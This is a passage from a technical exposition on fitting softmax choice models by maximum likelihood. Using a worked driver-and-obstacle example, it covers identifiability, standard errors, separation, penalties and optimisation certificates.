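The log-likelihood is concave, but the likelihood itself is not, which we can see by moving along a straight line from zero weights through the maximum and beyond. If we multiply the best weights by t, so that p = 3.30t and q = 2.20t, the gentle swerve in the obstacle example has probability 3ᵗ/(3ᵗ + 2) and each of the other actions has probability 1/(3ᵗ + 2).

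| t | Likelihood, in units of 10⁻⁵ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | −10.99 |
| 1 | 7.46 | −9.50 |
| 2 | 2.05 | −10.80 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −13.90 |
| 4 | 0.002 | −17.82 |

The likelihood is not concave, because it falls below the chord that joins its values at t = 2 and t = 4. At t = 3, the chord is at 1.03 × 10⁻⁵ and the likelihood is only 0.09 × 10⁻⁵. The log-likelihood lies above its corresponding chord at t = 3, where its value is −13.90 and the chord's is −14.31.

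A likelihood can't be concave over all possible weights unless it is constant. A concave function that slopes downwards anywhere must keep falling at least as steeply in that direction, so it eventually drops below zero, which a likelihood can't do because it is a probability. The likelihood of the softmax model has the weaker property of being log-concave, which means that it is positive and its logarithm is concave.

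A log-concave likelihood has a single peak, because the likelihood and its logarithm rise and fall together. This single-peak property, called quasiconcavity, is weaker than log-concavity. It means that for every height, the points where the function is at least that high form a convex set. A quasiconcave function can have flat stretches far below its peak, where a search that uses only the slope would stop. This cannot happen with a concave function, because its gradient is zero only at a maximum.

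The more important difference is that a sum of concave functions is always concave, while a sum of quasiconcave functions need not be quasiconcave. Boyd and colleagues warn of the same problem for quasiconvex functions. For example, the functions −log(1 + (θ − 3)²) and −log(1 + (θ + 3)²) arise from measuring an unknown θ twice, with results 3 and −3, when the errors follow the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Each function has a single peak, but their sum has two, at about 2.83 and −2.83. The sum is about −3.58 at both peaks and falls to −4.61 at zero. A log-likelihood is a sum with one term per observation, so it can have several peaks even if each term has only one. In the softmax model each term is concave, so adding observations never creates a second peak.

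## Which weights the data determine, and how precisely

Concavity rules out local maxima that are not global, but it allows a level ridge, a line of weight vectors that fit the record equally well. This happens when a driver can only go straight or swerve gently, because the odds between those two actions depend only on p − q. An observer can tell from the features alone whether a record will have such a ridge.

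### When the maximum is unique

The second derivative of L along a direction v is minus the sum over situations of the variance of v·φₖ. Softmax probabilities are never zero, so the variance in a situation is zero only if v·(φₖ − φⱼ) = 0 for every pair of available actions.

If some non-zero v meets this condition in every situation, L is constant along v, so it is not strictly concave. If no such v exists, every direction has a positive variance in at least one situation, whatever the weights. The second derivative of L is then negative along every line, so L is strictly concave.

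A set of vectors spans a space exactly when only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. This gives the rank condition:

L is strictly concave exactly when the differences φₖ − φⱼ between available actions, pooled over all situations, span the whole weight space.

A strictly concave function has at most one maximum, because the midpoint between two equally high maxima would be higher still.

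To check the condition, the observer picks a reference action in each situation and subtracts its features from those of the other actions. These differences form the rows of a matrix, and the condition holds if the matrix's rank equals the number of weights. In the obstacle example, with the gentle swerve as reference, the rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the maximum found earlier is the only one. The other nine encounters repeat the same rows, so they don't increase the rank. A situation with N actions gives at most N − 1 independent rows. With three actions, adding a third feature to this example would therefore leave a ridge, even if the driver met the obstacle many more times.

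Reverdy and Leonard's version of the condition needs a correction. Their matrix replaces the last option's features with zeros, which is valid only if all features are measured relative to that option. As written, a feature equal to 1 for every action passes their test, although it cannot affect any choice. When features are measured relative to the last option, that option contributes only zeros, so an observation with m options adds at most m − 1 to the rank, not the m assumed in their lower bound on the number of observations.

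When the differences do not span the space, the data cannot determine the part of the weight vector orthogonal to their span. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that, for a wide family of models including logit and probit, the log-likelihood is strictly concave on the span and constant in directions orthogonal to it. If a best weight vector exists, the others are that vector plus any vector orthogonal to the span.

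### Flat directions

A feature that is equal for all actions in every situation has zero differences and drops out of the likelihood. Rain, for example, may vary between encounters, but it is the same for every steering movement within an encounter. The observer can still test whether rain changes the driver's priorities by adding the product of rain and effort as a feature, since this product differs between actions on wet days.

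If two features are proportional, the data determine only a combination of their weights. If the observer enters steering effort in two units, with g₂ = kg₁, the cost contains q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ = (q₁ + kq₂)g₁, and any q₁ and q₂ with the same q₁ + kq₂ fit equally well. The same can happen with features that aren't proportional, because only the differences in features between actions affect the fit. In a lane three metres wide, a car that is a metres from the left edge is 3 − a metres from the right edge. From one action to another, these distances change by equal and opposite amounts, so the data determine only the difference between their weights.

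The log-likelihood also has a ridge whenever each action has its own constant cost to be estimated, because adding the same amount to every action's cost doesn't change the choice probabilities. For example, an observer might suspect that the driver likes going straight, and give each of the three actions a separate constant cost. The usual remedy is to set one of the constants to zero and read the others as differences from it.

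All points on a ridge give the same probabilities in the situations observed, but they can give very different probabilities in other situations. Suppose the driver could only go straight or swerve gently, and went straight twice and swerved six times. Every pair of weights with p − q = ln 3 reproduces these frequencies exactly. The table shows what three such pairs predict for an encounter where the driver can also swerve hard.

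| p | q | P(straight) | P(gentle) | P(hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 3.30 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 11.10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0001 |

A fitting program that stops somewhere on the ridge will report one of these pairs as if the data had chosen it.

### Why risk must be judged at a future state

The same reasoning explains why Jensen and colleagues evaluate risk at the future state x′(u), which depends on the steering movement u. If drivers judged risk at the car's present state x, the risk term Σⱼ pⱼfⱼ(x) would be the same for every steering movement, since all of them start from x. The term would drop out like the rain, and no amount of driving data would determine the weights p.

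How much it depends on u varies with the preview time. In the simplified car model, holding a turning rate u for the preview time δ at speed v moves the car sideways by about vuδ²/2. At 20 metres per second, one step of the steering grid (0.05 radians per second) shifts the car by 0.72 metres after 1.2 seconds, by 0.18 metres after 0.6 seconds and not at all when δ is zero. The effort features, squared acceleration and squared turning rate, depend only on the action, so they differ between actions at any preview time.

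Looking ahead is necessary but may not be enough. The obstacle feature falls from 1 at the obstacle to about 0.000015 one metre away. If every available action leads to a state farther away than that, the feature is practically zero for all of them. Only moments when some action would bring the car close to the obstacle provide information about the feature's weight, and there are few such moments in several kilometres of driving.

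Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually assigns rewards to the current state. The weights can still affect choices because the chooser considers the rewards of all the later states an action leads to. Jensen and colleagues consider only one future state, which keeps their features simple and their log-likelihood concave.

### Scale and ratios

The data determine only the product βθ of scale and weights, so one of the two must be fixed. Hess (2026), in *Nested logit*, shows that the same holds in models with many scales, one for each group of similar options. Multiplying all scales by a constant and dividing all coefficients by it leaves every probability unchanged, so the analyst must fix exactly one scale, and the size of the estimated coefficients depends on the value chosen.

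Conventions other than β = 1 also work. In the obstacle example, setting q = 1 and estimating β gives β = 2.20 and p = 1.5, and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) describes such a convention as picking one representative from a class of parameter values that all give the same choice probabilities. A quantity can be learned from the data only if it is the same throughout the class, which is true of choice probabilities and ratios of weights but not of levels of cost.

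Percentage differences in cost aren't meaningful either, because adding the same number to every cost changes them without changing the driver's behaviour. At the fitted weights, the gentle swerve costs 17 percent less than going straight, but adding 10 to every cost reduces the difference to 7 percent. Gao compares this to temperature, where warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000 percent in Celsius but 3.6 percent in kelvins.

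The data determine ratios of weights because the common factor cancels. Transport economists divide the weight on travel time by the weight on the fare to obtain a value of time in money. A ratio r can also be estimated directly by writing the cost as q(r × risk + effort). According to *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026), both methods give the same maximum, ratio and standard error. But the product qr is not linear in the unknowns, so the log-likelihood is not globally concave under the direct method, and it is safer to fit the weights first and divide afterwards.

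### Comparing two people

Suppose the fitted weights on risk and effort are 3.3 and 2.2 for Anna, and 6.6 and 4.4 for Ben. Ben may care more about risk and effort than Anna does, or he may only choose more consistently.

Carla's weights are 3.3 for risk and 4.4 for effort, so she would accept up to 0.75 units of effort to avoid a unit of risk, whereas Anna would accept up to 1.5. The data support this comparison if the observer measures risk and effort in the same units for both drivers. Carla may mind risk as much as Anna does and effort twice as much, or she may mind risk half as much and effort the same amount but have twice the scale. The data can't distinguish these explanations because both give the same weights.

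*The multinomial logit model* (Choice Modelling Academy, lecture slides, 2025) gives the same warning about whole studies: the scale is specific to each data set, so estimated coefficients are not comparable between data sets. An observer can test whether two drivers differ only in consistency by comparing two fits. The first has three unknowns: p and q, which both drivers share, and a factor for the second driver's scale. The second fits each driver separately and has four unknowns. If the separate fit is not clearly better, the data give no reason to think that the drivers' priorities differ.

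### From curvature to standard errors

Even when the maximum is unique, a record may determine the weights only imprecisely. The curvature of L at the maximum measures the precision. Let J be minus the Hessian of L at the maximum, which equals the sum of the feature covariances Covᵢ, and suppose the driver follows the model with true weights θ₀.

The gradient of L at θ₀ is the sum of expected minus observed features. The observed features in situation i are a random draw from the distribution whose covariance is Covᵢ, so the gradient averages zero and has covariance close to J. Near the maximum θ̂ the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, and since the gradient is zero at θ̂,

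∇L(θ₀) ≈ J(θ̂ − θ₀), hence θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ J⁻¹∇L(θ₀).

The covariance of the error θ̂ − θ₀ is therefore about J⁻¹JJ⁻¹ = J⁻¹. The square roots of the diagonal entries of J⁻¹ are the standard errors of the weights. In the obstacle example the inverse is

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| p | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| q | 2.50 | 1.67 |

so the standard errors are 2.0 for p and 1.3 for q, and the correlation between the two estimates is 2.5/√(4 × 1.67) = 0.97. For weights of 3.3 and 2.2 these errors are large. Yet the ratio p/q = 1.5 has a standard error of only 0.23.

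The reason lies in how the record determines the weights. It supplies two log-odds. The odds of a gentle swerve against going straight give p − q = ln 3, with a standard error of √(1/6 + 1/2) = 0.82, and the odds of a hard swerve against going straight give 2p − 3q = 0, with a standard error of √(1/2 + 1/2) = 1. Solving for the weights gives

p = 3(p − q) − (2p − 3q) and q = 2(p − q) − (2p − 3q).

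An error in the log-odds of the gentle swerve therefore reaches p three times over and q twice over, and pushes both in the same direction. The ratio depends mostly on whether 2p equals 3q, that is, on the balance between the driver's two kinds of departure from the gentle swerve. Dividing 2p − 3q by 2q gives p/q − 1.5, so its standard error is about 1/(2 × 2.20) = 0.23. The general rule for functions of estimates, the delta method, gives the same answer:

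Var(p/q) ≈ [Var(p) − 2r Cov(p, q) + r² Var(q)] / q², with r = p/q.

Here the bracket is 4 − 7.5 + 3.75 = 0.25. The shared error in p and q almost cancels.

With ten choices, though, the standard error of 0.23 makes the ratio look more precisely known than it is. The delta method treats L as quadratic and q as safely different from zero, but q is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. A likelihood-ratio interval avoids the quadratic approximation. At the 95 percent level, it contains every ratio for which some pair of weights has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the maximum. Zero weights are only 1.48 below the maximum, so ten choices cannot rule out a driver who picks at random. Since weights in any ratio can be made arbitrarily close to zero, the interval contains every ratio. With a hundred choices in the same proportions, zero weights would be 14.8 below the maximum, and the standard error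 of the ratio, then 0.07, would be more reliable.

### Which situations to add

The obstacle example determines the size of the weights imprecisely because all three actions cost nearly the same at the fitted ratio, so increasing both weights together changes the probabilities slowly. An experimenter could estimate the size more precisely by adding situations in which one action is clearly better than the rest and recording how often the driver fails to take it.

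Choices provide little information about the weights when the cost difference between the actions is too large. If one of two actions costs 10 units more than the other, the driver will choose the higher-cost action about once in 22,000 encounters, so almost every observation will be predictable. For a choice between two actions, the information about the overall size of the weights is greatest when the costs differ by 2.4 units, where the driver chooses the lower-cost action with a probability of about 92 percent.

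The Hessian does not depend on the choices, so the experimenter can compare plans in advance. The table assumes that the fitted weights are right. In the effort-only choice, two actions are equally risky and one takes one more unit of effort. In the easy choice, one action has no risk and no effort, another has one unit of risk and a third has one unit of effort.

| Record | Error of p | Error of q | Correlation | Error of p/q |
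|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 obstacles | 2.00 | 1.29 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 20 obstacles | 1.41 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| 10 obstacles, 10 effort-only choices | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 10 obstacles, 10 easy choices | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Easy choices add the most precision to the estimates of the individual weights and almost none to the estimate of their ratio. An experimenter who wants only the ratio should repeat the original obstacle.

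Boyd and colleagues treat this kind of planning as an optimisation problem for linear measurements with normal noise. One standard criterion, D-optimal design, minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region of plausible parameter values around the estimate. Another minimises the sum of the variances. The two criteria can rank plans differently. Repeating the obstacle shrinks the ellipse for p and q to 50 percent of its original area, and adding easy choices shrinks it to 52 percent, but the sum of the variances is 2.8 with the repeats and 1.7 with the easy choices. The precision of a plan doesn't depend on the unknown parameters for linear measurements, but in the softmax model it does, through the choice probabilities. The experimenter therefore has to guess the weights first and revise the plan as choices come in.

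### Models that become linear after a change of unknowns

The rank condition and the standard errors also apply to some models whose formulas look non-linear, because those formulas become linear when rewritten in terms of new unknowns. Reverdy and Leonard give three examples, in which each option i has a value Vᵢ and is chosen with probability proportional to exp(Vᵢ/τ), where τ is the temperature.

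- If the values are known and the temperature is not, the single unknown weight is 1/τ and the feature is Vᵢ. Known values fix the units, so here the scale is what the data determine.
- If the temperature falls over time as ν/log t with an unknown ν, the weight is 1/ν and the feature is Vᵢ log t.
- A learner may update the value of the option it last chose by α times the prediction error, the gap between the reward it received and the value it expected. If the observer knows the values before the update, the weights are 1/τ and α/τ, and the features are the old value and the prediction error for the option just chosen. The learning rate α is then a ratio of two weights.

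The learning example works for only one update. If the observer knows only the starting values, each later value depends on α through all the earlier updates, so the model is no longer linear.

For such cases, Reverdy and Leonard replace the cost with a linear approximation around a guessed parameter value. They applied this to 326 people who searched a 10 × 10 grid for high rewards, clicking one square at a time. Their model includes the searcher's initial beliefs about the rewards and a noise parameter ν. After the approximation, the first weight is 1/ν. For the 53 people who did well on one of the two reward maps, the estimate was 0.039, with a standard error of 0.001. For the 153 who did badly on that map, it was 0.36, with a standard error of 90.

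The paper compares the implied noise levels, about 25 for the good searchers and 3 for the poor ones, and concludes that the good searchers explored more. The standard errors do not support this conclusion, because the poor searchers' estimate is compatible with the good searchers' value and with almost any other. The same is true on the second map.

### What happens as the record grows

Two classical results justify standard errors. As the number of observations grows, the estimate approaches the true weights (consistency), and its error becomes approximately normal with covariance J⁻¹ (asymptotic normality). Reverdy and Leonard take both results from a standard econometrics reference. Both results assume that the choices follow the softmax model with fixed weights, that the average squares and products of the features are finite, and that the feature differences keep spanning the weight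 space on average, which ensures that the weights are identified and the log-likelihood is strictly concave.

The maximum-likelihood estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true weights θ₀ as the record grows. For any given θ, the average log-likelihood per observation approaches its expected value. This expected value is highest at θ₀, because its shortfall at any other θ is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and those implied by θ. In a large enough record, the average log-likelihood is therefore lower everywhere on a small circle centred on θ₀ than it is at θ₀. Because the function is concave, it cannot rise again beyond the circle, so its maximum must lie inside. Without concavity, we would need another argument to rule out a higher peak far away.

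The estimated weights are asymptotically normal because the gradient is a sum of many mean-zero terms, to which the central limit theorem applies. Their errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, provided the observations are independent. The driving simulator records 60 nearly identical entries a second, and treating these as independent could make the standard errors nearly eight times too small.

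In a simulation with ten options, one weight and a true value of 4, Reverdy and Leonard found that the normal approximation was accurate beyond about 100 choices. Below 50 choices the estimates were too high on average, and the same happened with a hundred options and three weights. Reverdy and Leonard attribute the bias to the chooser's tendency to pick the better option, but the shape of the log-odds function explains it more exactly. Suppose a driver takes the better of two actions with probability 0.9, so that the true log-odds are 2.20. In ten choices, the driver may well take the better action eight, nine or ten times, and the corresponding estimates are 1.39, 2.20 and infinity.

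## When no finite maximum exists

Every local maximum of a concave function is global, but a concave function may have no maximum. For example, −exp(−θ) is concave and keeps rising towards zero as θ increases, but never reaches it. The log-likelihood behaves the same way when larger weights always make the observed choices more probable. This happens if a driver chooses between two actions ten times and takes the better one every time.

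### Complete and quasi-complete separation

For each observed choice and each action the driver rejected there, let s = φₖ − oᵢ be the features of the rejected action minus those of the chosen one. The rejected action then costs θ·s more than the chosen one, and the log-probability of the choice is

log P(uᵢ | xᵢ) = −log(1 + Σ exp(−θ·s)),

with the sum running over the rejected actions. Moving from θ to θ + td multiplies each exponential by exp(−t d·s).

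A record has complete separation if some direction d gives d·s > 0 for every s. With d as the weights, every observed choice costs strictly less than its alternatives. If the weights are td, then as t grows, all the exponentials tend to zero and L rises towards zero, but L never reaches zero because softmax probabilities stay below one.

In quasi-complete separation, the weaker case, the best available d makes every observed choice one of the lowest-cost actions, with some alternatives tied and at least one strictly more costly. Moving θ along d leaves the tied terms unchanged and shrinks the others, so L rises towards a limit below zero. In both cases, a step along d from any finite θ increases L, so no finite θ maximizes it.

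Suppose the driver in the obstacle example swerves gently all ten times. The gentle swerve is strictly cheapest if p > q (it beats going straight) and 2q > p (it beats the hard swerve). Every ratio p/q strictly between 1 and 2 therefore explains the data perfectly as the weights grow. Along the ratio 1.5:

| p | q | P(gentle) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.58 | −5.51 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.79 | −2.40 |
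| 15 | 10 | 0.987 | −0.13 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.9999 | −0.0009 |

If the driver goes straight five times, swerves gently five times and never swerves hard, the two chosen actions are tied for cheapest only when p = q. With p = q = t, the three actions cost 2t, 2t and 3t, and the log-likelihood is L = −10 ln(2 + exp(−t)). As t increases from 0, L rises from −10.99 towards 10 ln(1/2) = −6.93, which it would reach only if the hard swerve had probability zero.

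Separation can also happen by chance. At this obstacle, any record that lacks one of the three actions is separated. A driver whose true probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 produces such a record in 21 percent of ten-choice samples. Doubling both of the driver's weights would raise the figure to 64 percent.

### The existence theorem

Theorem. Suppose the differences s span the weight space. Then L has a finite maximum exactly when every non-zero direction d gives d·s < 0 for at least one s.

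Statisticians call this condition overlap. Whatever weights we try, at least one observed choice did not have the lowest cost. Albert and Anderson proved the result for logistic regression in 1984, and *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates their theorem. McFadden had already given a condition of this kind for choice models in a 1974 paper, and *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (Mugnier, 2020) adapts it to repeated choices by the same people.

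We have seen that separation rules out a maximum. For the converse, suppose the record overlaps. Then for every weight vector of length one, some rejected action is cheaper than the chosen one. These vectors form a closed and bounded set, so there is a positive number c such that, for each of them, some rejected action is cheaper by at least c. At weights of length r, some rejected action is therefore cheaper by at least cr. The corresponding choice has a probability of at most exp(−cr), so L ≤ −cr. When r is large enough, L is lower than it is at zero weights, so L reaches its maximum at a finite distance from zero.

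Overlap is also equivalent to being able to multiply each s by some positive number so that the results add up to zero. At a finite maximum, the model's probabilities are such numbers, because the gradient condition is Σᵢ Σₖ πₖ(φₖ − oᵢ) = 0.

Sablica and colleagues give the general form in their October 2026 paper on the geometry of existence and uniqueness. It covers models where each outcome corresponds to a set of inequalities between hidden random quantities and thresholds that are linear in the parameters. Rankings, ordered survey answers and probit choices all fit. If the probabilities are continuous, overlap guarantees a finite maximum. If they also rise strictly whenever the thresholds move in the outcome's favour, overlap is necessary too. The proof does not require concavity or the spanning condition. Where flat directions exist, the test applies within the span of the differences.

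### What a perfectly consistent driver reveals

From the ten gentle swerves, the observer can infer that the driver would accept between one and two units of effort to avoid a unit of risk, but not where in that range the driver lies. The swerves put a lower limit on the weights but no upper limit. The weights whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of zero, its upper limit, all have p above 6.6 and q above 4.5. The 1.92 cutoff is only a rough guide with ten choices, but small weights clearly fit badly, since they would have produced some other action.

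When no finite maximum exists, the scale of the estimated weights grows without limit. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) uses a softmax model of language-model decisions in which this scale is called "sensitivity", and perfectly consistent choice corresponds to infinite sensitivity. The same difficulty arises when a model almost always defers to a human.

Under quasi-complete separation, some combinations of the weights can still have finite estimates. If the driver goes straight three times, swerves gently seven times and never swerves hard, both weights go to infinity, but their difference p − q converges to ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2026), in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models*, use this fact in a remedy for a broad class of regression models. They set aside the observations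 that the infinite coefficients predict perfectly and fit the rest, although under complete separation no observations remain. Coefficients that are not involved in the separation keep their usual estimates and standard errors.

### Detecting separation

Fitting programs do not always detect that no finite maximum exists. L flattens out as the weights grow, so a program may stop at an arbitrary point and report it as the answer. Mugnier constructed 30 observations, three for each of ten people, in which the outcome is 1 exactly when a feature exceeds 0.5. The ordinary logit command in the statistics package Stata reported that the feature predicts the data perfectly, but the conditional logit command stopped after a few steps and returned a coefficient of 592 with a standard error of 855 million.

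A linear program gives a reliable test before any fitting. In the form that Candès and Sur use, adapted to choices among several actions, it looks for the direction d that

maximises Σ d·s, subject to d·s ≥ 0 for every s and −1 ≤ dⱼ ≤ 1 for every weight.

If the best value is positive, the solution is a separating direction, and if it is zero, no direction separates the record. For the ten gentle swerves, the program returns (1, 1), which is at the edge of the range of ratios. Maximising the smallest d·s instead returns (1, 2/3), where the smallest d·s is positive, so the separation is complete.

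Variants of the program can also locate the problem. Sablica and colleagues analysed 300 answers to an Austrian survey about sharing health data. The fitted model had huge coefficients and no standard errors because of four respondents. They rated their knowledge at the highest level and their trust at one of the two lowest, and all gave the lowest willingness to share. Merging the two trust levels did not help, but removing the interaction between trust and knowledge restored overlap.

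The linear program has one unknown per weight and one constraint per rejected action per observation. It is trivial to solve for two weights but slow in the models that Correia and colleagues study, such as trade models with separate constants for every country and year. They replace it with a series of least-squares regressions, which are much faster to solve at that size. When the record is long, checking part of it can be enough. If that part overlaps and its differences span the same space as those of the whole record, then the whole record overlaps.

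### Many features and few choices

Separation becomes more likely as the number of features grows relative to the number of choices. The clearest result is for a driver who chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. With M choices, K features and feature differences in general position, Thomas Cover's work in the 1960s implies that the probability of separation equals the probability of getting fewer than K heads in M − 1 fair coin tosses. For 100 choices, that is about 2 percent with 40 features and 98 percent with 60. As M and K grow together, the rise in probability becomes a jump from 0 to 1 at K/M = 1/2.

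Candès and Sur found the corresponding jump for choices that do depend on the features. They assume that the feature differences follow a joint normal distribution and that the log-odds have a fixed standard deviation γ, which measures how strongly the features drive the choices. Without a constant cost for either action, the threshold is

h(γ) = min over t of E[max(0, tV − Z)²].

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and V is the standardised difference in cost between the two actions, positive if the driver took the lower-cost action and negative otherwise. As the record grows, the probability that a finite maximum exists goes to one if K/M is below h(γ) and to zero if it is above.

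When γ = 0, V is also standard normal, so the expectation is (1 + t²)/2 and its minimum is Cover's 1/2. As γ grows, V is almost always positive, and a large negative t brings the expectation close to zero. A given number of choices can therefore support fewer features when people choose more consistently.

Lopsided choices have a similar effect. If one of the two answers has probability 0.9 regardless of the features, the threshold falls to 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 observations, a finite maximum existed in every run with K/M below 0.24 and in none above 0.28.

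Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, showed that for normal features the number of choices needed is proportional to K times the length of the true weight vector, except when that length is small. Doubling a driver's consistency therefore doubles the number of choices needed. They also describe a probit result in which stronger signals tighten the error bound on the direction of the weights but loosen the bound on their length. The ten gentle swerves similarly constrain the ratio of the weights but not their size.

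These results don't carry over directly to driving, because features that are nearly zero except close to an obstacle are far from normally distributed. A model with a handful of features and thousands of choices is far below the threshold, but Chardon and colleagues show that for some other well-behaved distributions, the number of choices needed can grow exponentially with the length of the weight vector. The ratio K/M is a more direct concern in a study that gives every driver separate weights, because each new driver adds features as well as choices, so recruiting more drivers doesn't lower the ratio.

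### Penalties and priors

The most common remedy subtracts a quadratic penalty and maximises

L(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖², with λ > 0,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This function always has exactly one maximum. L is never positive, so the whole expression is at most −(λ/2)‖θ‖², which falls without limit in every direction. Being continuous, it must reach a highest value at some finite θ. Its second derivative along any direction of length one is at most −λ, so it is strictly concave and cannot have two maxima. The argument uses neither overlap nor the rank condition, so the penalty also removes ridges.

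For the ten gentle swerves, the answer depends heavily on λ:

| λ | p | q | p/q | P(gentle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 5.42 | 3.77 | 1.44 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 10.9 | 7.43 | 1.47 | 0.95 |

In the limit, all ratios between 1 and 2 fit the observed choices equally well, so the penalty determines the ratio of the weights as well as their size. The penalty's effect also depends on the units of the features, so analysts usually standardise them first.

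The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on each weight with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The estimate is the most probable weight vector given that prior and the record. Very large weights are implausible under this prior, which amounts to assuming that nobody is perfectly consistent.

Choosing λ by cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the record and checks its predictions on the rest, can fail under separation. After nine gentle swerves, the largest possible weights best predict the tenth, so cross-validation selects no penalty. *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with two almost identical simulated data sets of 100 observations each. In the separated one, cross-validation selected the smallest available penalty and the fit did not converge. In the other, a single additional event led it to select the largest, which shrank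 the coefficient to 0.06. A penalty fixed in advance gave coefficients of 1.54 and 0.65, respectively.

Firth's correction avoids the choice of λ by adding half the log determinant of the information matrix J to the log-likelihood. In the obstacle example, this is equivalent to adding half a choice to each action. The counts 0, 10 and 0 become 0.5, 10.5 and 0.5, which gives p = 9.13 and q = 6.09. Similarly, for logistic regression, the Diaconis–Ylvisaker prior replaces each observed response with a blend of that response and a prior probability (Sterzinger 2026, *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept*). Every action then receives a fraction of a choice, so the blended record always overlaps, and the estimate is unique if the features have full rank.

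A finite estimate can still mostly reflect the prior. In Helzner's simulations, a realistic number of choices determined the sensitivity well but left the distribution over beliefs and utilities close to the prior. Refitting with a different prior shows how much of an estimate comes from the observed choices.

### Bounds on the weights

An observer can also limit every weight to a fixed range. L then has a maximum, because it is continuous and the set of allowed weights is closed and bounded. When the record is separated, at least one weight ends up at its limit. For the ten gentle swerves, capping both weights at 10 gives p = 10 and q = 6.90, and capping them at 20 gives p = 20 and q = 13.56. The sizes of the weights therefore depend on the cap, and they are informative only if the observer has an independent reason for choosing it. Requiring the weights to be non-negative does not help,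 because they can still grow without limit.

### More varied situations

Unlike penalties and bounds, new situations can add information about the driver. For example, a narrow road might rule out the gentle swerve, so that the driver must go straight or swerve hard. If a consistent driver then swerves hard, 2p > 3q, which narrows p/q from between 1 and 2 to between 1.5 and 2. More situations can narrow the range further.

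The estimated size of the weights remains infinite until the driver makes a choice that is inconsistent with every ratio in the remaining range. An even split on the narrow road would not be enough, because a perfectly consistent driver with p/q = 1.5 is indifferent there. A better test is a choice between two actions with equal risk, one of which takes slightly more effort, say 0.1 units. A driver with q = 2.20 would choose the more effortful action 45 percent of the time. One choice of that action, together with one choice of the easier action and the ten gentle swerves, makes the record overlap.

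This remedy assumes that the driver has the same weights and scale in the new situations as in the old ones. It also fails if the driver never takes the costlier action, because the record then stays separated no matter how long it is. Correia and colleagues give the similar example of a trade embargo, which predicts zero exports however many years of data one collects.

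## Finding the global maximum

If the feature differences span the weight space and the record overlaps, L has exactly one maximum, which the observer usually has to find numerically. Because L is concave, the search can start anywhere, and the observer can calculate how much L could still increase.

### Convex search regions

The proof that every local maximum is global uses the line segment from a local maximum to a supposedly higher point. If the observer restricts the weights, the proof still works as long as the set of allowed weight vectors is convex, meaning that the segment between any two of them contains only allowed vectors. Non-negative weights, weights between fixed limits, and weights with p ≥ q each form a convex set.

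Restricting the weights to a set that isn't convex can create a false peak, a local maximum that isn't the global one. For example, an observer might remove the ambiguity of scale by requiring the weight vector to have length one. The allowed vectors then form a circle, which isn't convex because the line segment between two points on it leaves the circle. In the obstacle example, L has two local maxima on this circle: −10.32 at about (0.81, 0.59) and −11.77 at about (−0.86, −0.50). A search that starts near the second one stops there and returns weights for a driver who is attracted to both risk and effort. Allowing every length up to one turns the circle into a disc, which is convex, and the false peak disappears.

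### How much higher L could go

A concave function never rises above its tangent plane. If θ* is the best allowed weight vector, then at any θ

L(θ*) − L(θ) ≤ ∇L(θ)·(θ* − θ) ≤ max over allowed v of ∇L(θ)·(v − θ).

The observer doesn't know θ*, but can compute the right-hand side whenever the allowed region is closed and bounded. Pokutta (2023), in *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, calls this quantity the Frank–Wolfe gap and uses it as a certificate of optimality. The gap is zero exactly at the allowed vectors with the highest log-likelihood. If each weight has a lower and an upper limit, each component of the maximising v is at its upper limit where the corresponding component of the gradient is positive and at its lower limit where it is negative.

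Suppose both weights in the obstacle example must lie between 0 and 10. At p = q = 1 the gradient is (2.67, −3.12), so L can rise by at most 2.67 × 9 + 3.12 × 1 = 27.1. The maximum is actually only 1.12 higher than L at this point. The bound is loose far from the maximum and tightens as the gradient shrinks.

Without limits on the weights, a small gradient doesn't guarantee that the log-likelihood is near its maximum, because a gentle slope can continue for a long way. The quadratic penalty from the previous section provides a guarantee without limits. With penalty λ, the objective curves downwards by at least λ in every direction, so by a bound from Boyd and colleagues, it is at most ‖gradient‖²/(2λ) below its maximum. They warn that the minimum curvature is usually unknown, but here it is at least λ, which the observer chose.

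### The maximum-entropy problem

At an unconstrained maximum, the model's expected feature totals equal the observed totals. *Moment-Matching Conditions for Exponential Families with Conditioning or Hidden Data* (2020) calls these equalities the classic "moment-matching" conditions. Many other sets of probabilities also match the totals, such as the set that gives each observed choice probability one. Of all these sets, the fitted softmax probabilities have the highest entropy.

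To prove this, let rᵢ be any probability distribution over the actions in situation i, and consider the problem

maximise Σᵢ H(rᵢ), subject to Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖφᵢₖ = Σᵢ oᵢ.

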